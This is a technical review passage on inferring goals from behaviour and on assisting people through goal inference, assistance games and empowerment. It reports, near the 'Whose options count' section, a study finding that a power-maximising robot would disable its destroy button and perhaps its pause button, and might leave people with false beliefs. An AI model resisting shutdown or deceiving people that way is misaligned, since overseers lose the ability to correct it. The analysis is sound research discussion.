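They argue that splitting the posterior over goals into one factor per step loses nothing. In the maximum-entropy model, ln p(g | τ) is the sum of the rewards at each step, plus ln p(g) and minus ln Z_g, up to a normalising constant. If all demonstrations have T steps, the log of each step's factor can be that step's reward plus 1/T of ln p(g) − ln Z_g. Multiplying these factors and normalising gives the exact posterior, so a correct set of factors exists, as they claim.

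Training may not find it, because the formula as printed has no normaliser. Its logarithm is therefore a sum of separate terms, and maximising the sum trains each factor by itself to predict the goal from one step. Suppose the office worker wants coffee 80% of the time, and she walks ten steps down the corridor before the fork. These steps give no evidence about her goal, so each factor should learn to give odds of 4 to 1 for the kitchen. Multiplying the ten factors gives odds of about a million to one, although the correct odds are still 4 to 1.

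With separately trained factors, the correct combination is

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) × ∏ₜ p(g | sₜ, aₜ) / p(g | sₜ)

The division removes what the observer already knew before seeing each action. For the ten uninformative steps, every ratio is 1.

Another restriction is that the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and a product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, with a single peak. This product can't represent a belief that the worker is going to either the kitchen or the printer. Its peak may fall between them, where nobody would go, as happened with the average taxi destination.

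These faults matter less for imitation than for measuring uncertainty, because the agent uses only the most likely goal. In every environment tested, the step-by-step model did better than one that took in the whole trajectory. Wantlin and colleagues attribute this to its having fewer parameters. That is plausible, and it means that a model that loses information in principle could still be worth using if it trains well.

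### When visited states are mistaken for rewards

The main rival to this method uses forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. Instead of practising for particular goals, the agent learns a summary of where its policies lead. The successor measure M(s′ | s, a) is the discounted amount of time a policy will spend in s′ after action a in state s. With this measure, the value of an action under any reward is a simple sum:

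Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) r(s′)

The method approximates M as a product of two learned vectors. A forward vector F(s, a, z) describes the future of a state, and a backward vector B(s′) describes how to reach one. The vector z selects a policy, which in each state picks the action with the highest F·z. To find the policy for a reward r, the agent computes

z = E[r(s) B(s)]

averaged over the training data. If the representation is exact, Touati and Ollivier prove that the resulting policy is optimal for r, whatever r is.

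An imitator has no reward r, so it needs another way to choose z. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) proposes several. The simplest is to average B over the states in the demonstration, which takes less than five seconds, while some earlier methods needed hours for each new behaviour. Averaging B this way is equivalent to giving each state a reward equal to its share of the demonstration divided by its share of the training data.

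Wantlin and colleagues criticise this rule using an example with two states. The agent starts in s₁. Action a₁ keeps it there, while a₂ moves it to s₂ with probability one half, and it can never leave s₂. A demonstrator who wants to be in s₂ always chooses a₂. With γ = 0.5, the discounted share of time is two thirds in s₁ and one third in s₂. If an imitator takes these shares as rewards, s₁ looks twice as valuable as s₂, so the imitator chooses a₁ and stays in s₁.

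The mistake is to ignore how easy each state is to occupy, which Z would account for. The demonstrator spent two thirds of its time in s₁, but an agent that wanted s₁ could have spent all its time there. It spent one third of its time in s₂, which is the most any agent could achieve. Its behaviour is therefore optimal for s₂ and poor for s₁.

In this world, the mistake occurs only when γ is below two thirds, far below the usual values. But it could also occur at γ = 0.99 if a₂ worked less than about 1% of the time, so the risk is mainly with goals that take a long time to reach.

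The proof also uses the demonstrator's shares alone as the reward, without dividing by the training data. That is correct only if the data contain both states equally often. Suppose the data come from an agent that acts at random in the same world and discounts in the same way. Then s₁ makes up 80% of the data, the inferred rewards are 0.83 for s₁ and 1.67 for s₂, and the imitator correctly chooses a₂. Dividing by the training data therefore partly accounts for difficulty, but how much depends on which agent collected the data. The counterexample shows only that the rule can fail.

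The failure comes from treating the demonstrator's visits as rewards and then maximising them. Wantlin and colleagues instead blame the assumption that matching the distribution of visited states is enough to infer the expert's policy, but a policy that matched the demonstrator's visit proportions of two thirds and one third would have to choose a₂. Another of Pirotta and colleagues' rules matches expected future visits and would get this example right. So would a third rule, which picks the z that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable and so maximises the likelihood from the opening section, with z in place of the goal.

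In Pirotta and colleagues' tests, the flaw made little difference. They gave each method one demonstration and scored the imitator's total reward as a percentage of the expert's. Averaging the visited states scored 68.8%, fitting the actions scored 68.2%, and matching future visits scored only 50.9%. A rule that used states from the demonstration as goals did best, with 76.6%, but it applies to fewer tasks. Imitators built on DIAYN's skills scored between 13% and 30%.

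Later work uses both kinds of rule. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, fit z to the demonstrator's actions, so the counterexample doesn't apply to their method. They are concerned that these models fail when the environment changes, for example when a surface becomes more slippery. They leave the trained model unchanged and choose the z that does best under the worst plausible change. Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossBFM*, transfer a model trained on one humanoid robot to others. The original model copies a movement by adding up B over a short stretch of the movement ahead, while the new robots use an encoder trained to predict the original model's B from the movement's latest frames. The objection matters less here because a robot copying a movement is supposed to reproduce the visited states, not infer their purpose.

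### Imitating 2,000 demonstrations

Wantlin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for points (Reacher), a larger arm that pushes an object (Pusher) and the four-legged ant. They trained an expert with the same contrastive algorithm, but let it practise on the goals that would appear in the test. The expert then produced 2,000 demonstrations, each with a different goal drawn from the test distribution, and the imitator received one at a time.

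Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning had a higher imitation score than both baselines in every environment. One baseline, which copied the action taken in the most similar state in the demonstration, did reasonably well on Reacher but scored below 20% on the more complex robots. The other was a forward-backward model with the averaging rule.

Other tests indicate that most of the difference in the second comparison comes from how well the agents had learned to act, rather than from the problem the counterexample describes. When both methods took the last state of the demonstration as the goal, the forward-backward model still achieved only a small fraction of the contrastive method's score. Giving it the goal inferred by the contrastive method's goal model raised its score but did not close the gap.

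The forward-backward model was also at a disadvantage because it normally learns from a large existing dataset, and here it had to collect its own data. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration might improve it. The model is also trained to handle every possible reward, while their agent is trained only to reach states, which gives their agent an advantage when all the test tasks involve reaching a state.

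They also separated the effect of GoalKDE from that of goal inference. On Reacher, an agent that chose its own practice goals scored almost perfectly, and in some environments it did better than one that practised on the test goals. On Pusher and the ant it did worse. When the researchers told the agent the true goal, its score rose considerably. Imperfect goal inference explained most of the loss on Pusher, while on the ant the main cause was probably the mismatch between practice goals and test goals.

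Wantlin and colleagues tested exploration in larger spaces using three mazes that a point agent had to learn to navigate. The agent practised for 40 million steps in the smallest maze and 120 million in the largest. They report that GoalKDE did about as well as practising on the test goals and coped well with the larger spaces.

Using the last state as the goal was a strong baseline for these experts, because they could reach their targets and stay there. Inferring the goal matters more when the important moment comes earlier, as in a jump, which ends with the ant back on the ground.

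The researchers therefore trained two further experts with ordinary rewards, one for running forwards at a minimum speed and one for jumping to a target height. To make these tasks fit the method, they added the ant's height and velocity to the goal space. Running forwards then becomes "reach a state with this forward velocity". The imitator lost less reward relative to these experts than the forward-backward model did. This shows that a goal state can summarise some tasks not defined by a goal, provided the goal space includes the right quantities.

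### Simulators, human demonstrators and tasks without a goal state

All this practice took place in simulation. The experiments used a code base from *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024), which can run millions of steps in minutes on a single graphics processor. With the enlarged goal space, the ant needed 600 million steps. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need almost a year of continuous practice to match that, and its attempts at jumping could damage it. The last case covers how much exploration an agent needs in theory before it can infer rewards.

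None of the demonstrations came from people. In most tests, the same algorithm produced both the demonstrator and the imitator, so the demonstrator fit the model's assumptions about as well as a demonstrator can. People hesitate, plan badly and change their minds, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model of efficient behaviour would misread some of this behaviour. Each type of policy was also trained with only one random seed, so the 2,000 demonstrations show how scores vary between goals, but not how they would vary if the training were repeated.

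The theory and the experiments differ most in how they treat randomness. The theory sets the entropy weight α to 1, which is harmless because the reward can be rescaled to match. The experiments use 0.00001, so the entropy bonus has very little influence unless the values it competes with are equally small. An agent with almost no randomness repeats its preferred route to each goal, and the goal model then gets few examples of the other routes a demonstrator might take.

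Some tasks also have no goal state. A guard who patrols between two doors isn't trying to end up at either of them, and a waiter must keep a tray level for the whole walk. Wantlin and colleagues suggest richer goals, such as ones expressed in language, as future work.

Another option is to divide a demonstration into a sequence of goals. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues argue in *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* that this can make an agent short-sighted, because the quickest way to reach one goal may spoil its chances of reaching the next. For example, a robot that only has to touch a ball may knock it out of reach. Rupf and colleagues instead use a learned model of the world to bring the imitator's whole distribution of visited states close to the demonstrator's. Their agent can copy behaviour that has no single goal state, but it doesn't infer the behaviour's purpose.

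## Helping a person with or without inferring their goal

Wantlin and colleagues' agent infers a goal so that it can pursue that goal itself, whereas an assistant has to help someone who is still pursuing theirs. If the office worker comes down the corridor carrying a tray, a robot that has inferred she is going to the kitchen can open that door for her. A robot that opens both doors will also help, and it doesn't need to infer where she is going. Researchers have built assistants of both kinds and disagree about which design is better.

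### Sharing control of a robot arm

Steering a robot arm with joysticks is slow and tedious, so engineers often let the robot add movements of its own. Most early systems predicted which object the user wanted, then helped with that one. On a crowded table, the prediction may stay uncertain until the robot's hand has almost reached the object, when there is little left to help with. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built an assistant that helps with all the likely goals at once.

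For each object, the soft value recursion gives the probability of every joystick input, and Bayes' rule turns the inputs so far into a goal posterior. The assistant then looks for the action a that minimises

Σ_g p(g | inputs) × Q_g(x, a, u)

where x is the arm's position, u is the user's current input and Q_g is the cost still to come if the goal is g. The cost includes a penalty for departing from what the user commanded.

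Suppose the hand is at (0, 0), the two objects are at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the cost function is the distance to the goal. Moving forward one unit to (0, 1) shortens the distance to either object from 2.24 to 1.41. The assistant can therefore make this move while it still considers the two objects equally likely to be the goal, whereas a system that waits for a confident prediction would do nothing.

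The posterior over the user's goal uses only the user's inputs as evidence. If it also used the movements of the robot's hand, the robot would move towards its best guess and then count that movement as evidence for the guess. Ziebart and colleagues' destination ratio therefore can't be used here, because it depends only on where the hand started and where it is now.

Averaging the Q-values amounts to assuming that the robot will learn the true goal after its next step. The robot therefore never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the user keeps supplying inputs, and because a robot that kept testing people would probably frustrate them.

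Ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They finished faster and used the joysticks less with the new method than with a predict-first method. Even so, they leaned towards the predict-first method, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-first) to 7 (prefer the new method), although this preference was not statistically significant. One complained that the new system seemed to have a mind of its own. Users who liked it let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its course, while those who disliked it often steered against it. A longer version of the work, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), extends the method to people and robots working side by side, and reports less idle time and fewer collisions than with predict-first methods.

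### Assistance games

Javdani and colleagues assumed that users ignore the help they are getting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this assumption and modelled the person and the robot as two players in one game, now usually known as an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The best pair of policies maximises

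E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

If the person wants coffee, the robot earns reward when she gets some, not when the robot does. The objective contains no goal-inference term, so the robot gains from learning θ only because it can then help her more, and she gains from revealing θ for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, although finding the best policies is still hard.

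They also show that a person should sometimes behave inefficiently to teach the robot. In their example, the person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the true θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

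| Person makes | Her reward | Robot then makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the person makes two staples, which is the efficient choice, the robot infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes far too many staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later. With optimal play she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an efficient worker would do so only at exactly 0.5.

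What the robot should infer when she makes one of each therefore depends on what it thinks she would have made under every other θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The dependence is also a weakness, since the robot will misread the person if it expects efficient work when she is teaching, or teaching when she is just doing the job.

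Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching a robot on a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions. The robot inferred the reward with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then acted alone. It lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the second-best area. Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour, because if it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead it to expect the same path. The teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, and few people would know this.

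### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and the assistant doesn't know the plan. Ten block types (counting air) and 1,100 positions allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward is 1 for a correct change to the building and −1 for a wrong one.

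An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped the builder. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network uses observations of the game to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

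The choice of human model mattered greatly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated builder to be approximately Boltzmann-rational and others to imitate recordings of five people. The Boltzmann-style builder had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 12.2 on real people's actions, compared with 1.9 for the best imitator, and it finished houses much faster than people do. The imitators built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The team chose a hybrid that plans ahead but favours humanlike moves.

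With this simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke a block it had misplaced, the assistant often removed similar mistakes without further prompting. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so it had a good prior over what people might build.

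Language models extend the approach to goals that nobody has listed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language and updates it during a conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which the assistant can act or talk to the user. In such a game, a clarifying question is worth asking when the expected benefits of the answer outweigh the burden of asking. The paper's tests use simulated users, but the assistant's model of a user deliberately differs from the simulator. This makes the tests harder and more realistic than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid, where the teacher and learner were designed to fit each other.

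### Assistance via empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), proposed leaving the goal out. Their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, the most that her actions could influence where she ends up. When outcomes are certain, this is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c × empowerment of the person

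where R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C lets the person reach every destination available to them, so opening A or D adds nothing. A robot that infers a goal might wrongly conclude that the person wants to go through B and leave them unable to reach C.

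Du and colleagues compared the two designs by simulating a person on a grid, trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The goal-inference assistant updated a list of candidate goals after each of the person's moves. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
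|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Assistant told the true goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

With a short list of candidate goals that included the true one, inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster. If the true goal was missing from the list, inference failed in almost half of the trials from the centre. In these failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the goal, and the person walked up to the block and waited. The waiting gave the assistant no further evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out.

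The third row shows a different problem. The list included the true goal, but the assistant acted while it was still unsure, and it learned nothing from the person's waiting because of how it modelled the person. If its model had assumed that people wait beside blocked goals, the waiting would have been strong evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues' results also show that an assistant can infer a goal from a huge set of possibilities if it has a good prior and a good model of the person.

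Empowerment takes a lot of computation, so in a test with real people Du and colleagues instead simulated random actions from the current state and measured the variance of the resulting states. Variance can rank situations wrongly. Someone who can reach only −10 or +10 on a line has two options and a variance of 100, while someone who can reach any whole number from −2 to 2 has five options and a variance of 2. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) listed the assumptions about noise and the simple test domains among the paper's limitations.

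Twenty people played Lunar Lander with a copilot that could change their commands but couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the variance bonus, and 17% of the time when it didn't. The bonus made the copilot steady and slow the craft, which left the steering to the player. In training, both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site, so the study shows that empowerment can usefully supplement a task reward, but not that it can replace one. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can reach few other positions once it has touched down.

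### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a measure that an assistant could learn in more complicated settings, including from images. They replaced the best behaviour a person could adopt with the person's actual behaviour:

effective empowerment = E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here s⁺ is a randomly drawn future state, with each time step γ times as likely to be drawn as the one before. The measure is high when knowing the person's current action helps to predict s⁺. The sum also gives the assistant a reason to prepare for the person's later choices.

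Suppose both doors in the office corridor are locked. The worker ends up in the corridor whichever way she turns, so the mutual information is zero. If the assistant unlocks both doors and she turns each way half the time, the mutual information rises to 0.693 nats, assuming the two turns lead permanently to different places.

Effective empowerment also depends on how predictable the person is. If she wants coffee and turns left 88% of the time, her effective empowerment is 0.365 nats, and at 99.8% it is about 0.02. Ordinary empowerment would be 0.693 nats in both cases, because the same doors are open. An assistant that maximises the effective version therefore gets less credit for helping somebody decisive, and has some incentive to lead people into situations where their choices are hard to predict. This matters less if the person's goals vary, since her behaviour then looks varied to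 an assistant that doesn't know the goal.

To estimate the measure, Myers and colleagues used contrastive learning, much as Wantlin and colleagues did for their critic. Three networks turn their inputs into vectors: φ for the state and both players' actions, φ′ for the state and the robot's action alone, and ψ for a future state. After training, and up to constants, the products of these vectors approach

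φ · ψ = ln [p(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / p(s⁺)]

φ′ · ψ = ln [p(s⁺ | s, aᴿ) / p(s⁺)]

Subtracting one from the other cancels p(s⁺) and gives the assistant's reward:

r = (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ ln [p(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / p(s⁺ | s, aᴿ)]

If the kitchen makes up 40% of the worker's future after a left turn but 20% on average over both turns, the assistant receives a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, when the worker turns left and later visits the kitchen. The average of this reward is the mutual information. The assistant repeatedly collects experience with the person, updates the three networks and improves its policy with soft actor-critic. It never estimates what the person wants, but it must observe the person's actions.

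### A floor under the average reward

Being able to influence the future isn't the same as getting what one wants. Myers and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For a γ close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is 2.718 and β is the person's rationality. With β = 1, an effective empowerment of 0.04 would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

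The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable, and that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely to describe what the person wants. In a kitchen, wanting to serve soup would then be no more likely than wanting to stand in a corner. The theorem's result is an average over all these possible goals, so it guarantees nothing for a person with a particular goal.

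The proof also shows that the assistant's guarantee depends on how much an observer could infer about the person's goal, even though the assistant doesn't infer it. Over a very long horizon, the direct effect of one action fades, and the action helps predict the distant future only through what it reveals about the person's lasting aims. Myers and colleagues use this to show that effective empowerment can't exceed the mutual information between the person's actions and their reward function.

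The next step of the printed proof seems too strong. It bounds the information that the person's actions carry about the reward by (βv/e)², where v is the average value of those actions. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and either is equally likely to be the good one. At β = 1 the person picks the good one 73% of the time, so the choice carries 0.111 nats, but the bound is only 0.072. The theorem may still hold with a different constant or a different argument. As it stands, it is better treated as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

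### Results in a simulated kitchen

On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method eventually matched the 2020 one, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that acted at random, while the new one still helped. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

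| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three. However, the reward-inference assistant did no better than random actions in one kitchen and much worse than random in another, so it isn't a strong representative of its approach, and the comparison is less informative than it looks. Myers and colleagues didn't test an assistant that plans with a goal posterior and a learned human model, as Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant does.

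All the people in these experiments were simulated. In Overcooked, the person was a network trained to copy recorded players, and it didn't adapt, get annoyed or object to the assistant's behaviour. Real users objected to Javdani and colleagues' robot arm, even though it made them faster.

In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Its objective rewarded this because following the person's lead increased the effect of the person's actions. Somebody who just wanted soup might have preferred the assistant to finish the other pot.

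*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often start with useful suggestions and then write functions the programmer didn't want. The trained assistant completes predictable text and leaves design decisions to the programmer. The dependence on predictability helps here, since the programmer loses little control when the assistant writes a line that was easy to predict. The assistant still has to predict what the programmer would write, but it doesn't need to know what the finished program is for.

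### When people want fewer options

The most serious difficulty for empowerment is that people often choose to narrow their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant devoted to keeping their options open would have a reason to obstruct them. It would have the same reason to obstruct someone signing a lease or going to bed before an early flight. An assistant that infers goals handles these cases easily, provided that its list of possible goals includes the person's.

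Counting outcomes can also overstate a person's control. If an assistant gives somebody 100 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, her empowerment is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even though she doesn't know what any button does. Effective empowerment also overstates her control, because random presses still determine what happens.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that takes the person's understanding into account. Their robot considers many goals that a person might have, without trying to learn which one she does have. For each goal g it estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve g if she tried. Her power, in bits, is

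W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)²

With 100 labelled buttons and no slips, every V is 1 and her power is 6.6 bits. Without labels, every V is 0.01 and her power is −6.6 bits, so the robot gains a lot by labelling the buttons. Squaring V makes the measure favour reliable options over lotteries.

The measure also discourages offering too many options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or 19 for β = 3. For similar reasons, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it carries out a command.

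This design doesn't commit to one inferred goal, but it still needs a model of the person. V(g) depends on the robot's assumptions about how carefully a person would pursue each goal, what habits she has and how she expects others to behave. Mistakes in these assumptions would distort the measure, much as they distort a goal posterior. The robot also needs a set of possible goals, but this set can be very broad because the robot never has to pick one.

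Heitzig and Potham analysed some side effects that would worry many users. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either, it will usually disable the destroy button, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it estimates that it is very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. It may also leave people with false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make them coordinate badly. In their one learning experiment, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a simulated person's way in all five training runs. The world was a small grid with one person, so the more troubling behaviour could not appear.

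### Whose options count

An assistant that serves one person may harm others. For example, it could fill a shared corridor with boxes to clear that person's office. Myers and colleagues note that their method could be used to target a single individual, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that takes power away from a political opponent.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those with little. If X is the sum inside the logarithm that defines a person's power, the robot tries to keep the total of 1/X across people low. Two people with two certain options each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to a single option, the total exceeds 1 even if the other gains a million options, so no gain for one person can compensate for taking away the other's last real choice. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a person in the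 formula.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) provides simulated grids for studying this problem, each with an assistant, a user and a bystander. One assistant maximises the user's empowerment, and another infers the user's goal and acts on it. Neither objective includes the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers measure only after training. Neither assistant is therefore penalised for pushing a box into the bystander's path when that helps the user.

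## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

An assistant that acts on an inferred goal can do harm if the inference is wrong. Observing the agent for longer corrects some errors in the inference, but others would remain even if the observer knew exactly what the agent does in every state. Several rewards can produce the same behaviour, an agent's mistakes can look intentional, and some systems that seem to pursue a goal may not have one.

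### Different rewards, the same behaviour

The maximum-entropy model can rule out the zero reward from the opening section, but other ambiguities remain.

Suppose the office worker moves between her desk and the kitchen. At each step she either stays or goes to the other place, and her discount factor γ is 0.5. The table shows three rewards she might have.

| Step | Likes being in the kitchen | Likes ending a step in the kitchen | Likes arriving, dislikes leaving |
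|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk to kitchen | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitchen to desk | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The soft value recursion gives the same policy for all three rewards. Wherever she is, she chooses the kitchen next 62% of the time. Under the first reward, going to the kitchen brings no immediate reward, but its value is 1 higher than the desk's, which discounting reduces to 0.5. Under the last, arriving brings a reward of 1, but the kitchen's value is 1 lower than the desk's because leaving it is penalised. Discounting reduces that difference to 0.5, so the kitchen's net advantage is again 0.5.

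These rewards differ by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, Φ is 0 for the desk and 0, 1 or 2 for the kitchen. In the sum of discounted rewards, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

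Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given maximum-entropy policy. For any choice of values v(s), exactly one reward produces the observed policy and gives the states those values:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Even an observer who knows the policy and the transition probabilities exactly can choose v freely. In the example, a reward consists of four numbers, and the policy places only two constraints on them. The observer can still change the kitchen's potential or add a constant to every reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where rewards in situations the agent never encounters are also undetermined.

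The ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that potential shaping does not change the ranking of policies. An assistant could therefore use any of the three rewards to choose a policy for the worker in this office.

But if she becomes more patient, the rewards lead to different predictions. With γ = 0.9 she would choose the kitchen 71% of the time under the first reward, 62% under the second and 52% under the third. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people change their decisions when their circumstances change.

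### What further evidence or a baseline adds

How the worker's choices change with her patience is also evidence about her reward. An observer who sees her choose the kitchen 62% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 71% at γ = 0.9 can conclude that she has the first reward, up to an additive constant. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two environments with different discount factors or transition probabilities is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way.

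*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition under which observations from two environments fail to identify the reward. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment has the same effect as shaping it with another in the second, the original and shaped rewards both fit both sets of observations. A second office where every action has the same effect as in the first would therefore add no information. A slightly different office might add little, because small errors in the estimated policies could become large errors in the inferred reward.

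A known deadline can be enough in a single environment, provided the reward stays the same over time. On her last step, the worker has no future to consider, so her choice depends only on the immediate reward. Under the three rewards, she would go from her desk to the kitchen 50%, 62% and 73% of the time, respectively. Cao and colleagues show that when outcomes are certain and the agent can stay put at the start, a deadline one step longer than the journey to the farthest state is enough. In the two-place office, that means a deadline of two steps.

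Another option is to assume the reward of one action in each state as a baseline. The formula above then determines v and every other reward. GLADIUS and the study of serialised fiction both relied on such an assumption. But the result depends on the baseline. If the observer assumes that staying put is worth zero in both places, the answer is the third reward. Assuming that every step ending at the desk is worth zero gives the second, and assuming that the reward can depend only on where a step begins gives the first. The worker's behaviour in this office fits all three assumptions equally well.

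### Telling goals from planning errors

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean the process that turns a reward into a policy, and ask whether an observer who knows someone's policy perfectly can work out both the planner and the reward.

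Suppose builders have blocked the short way to the kitchen. Each morning the worker walks up to the barrier, turns round and takes the long way. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants coffee and keeps forgetting about the barrier.
- She wants to visit the barrier before having coffee, and plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to avoid coffee, but always does the opposite of what would help.

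Any reward can explain any observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem, since each reward can still be paired with a planner that matches her behaviour there too.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue as follows:

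1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a correct pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the "fixed routine" explanation, or into one where she wants exactly what she does.
3. Those explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A few extra lines also reverse both the planner and the reward, so "wants to avoid coffee and always fails" is about as simple as the true explanation.

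This argument works even if the shortest description of her behaviour contains a part that represents coffee and a part that searches for routes. The "fixed routine" explanation can include both parts in the planner and set the reward to zero, so a preference for short programs doesn't determine which part to call the goal.

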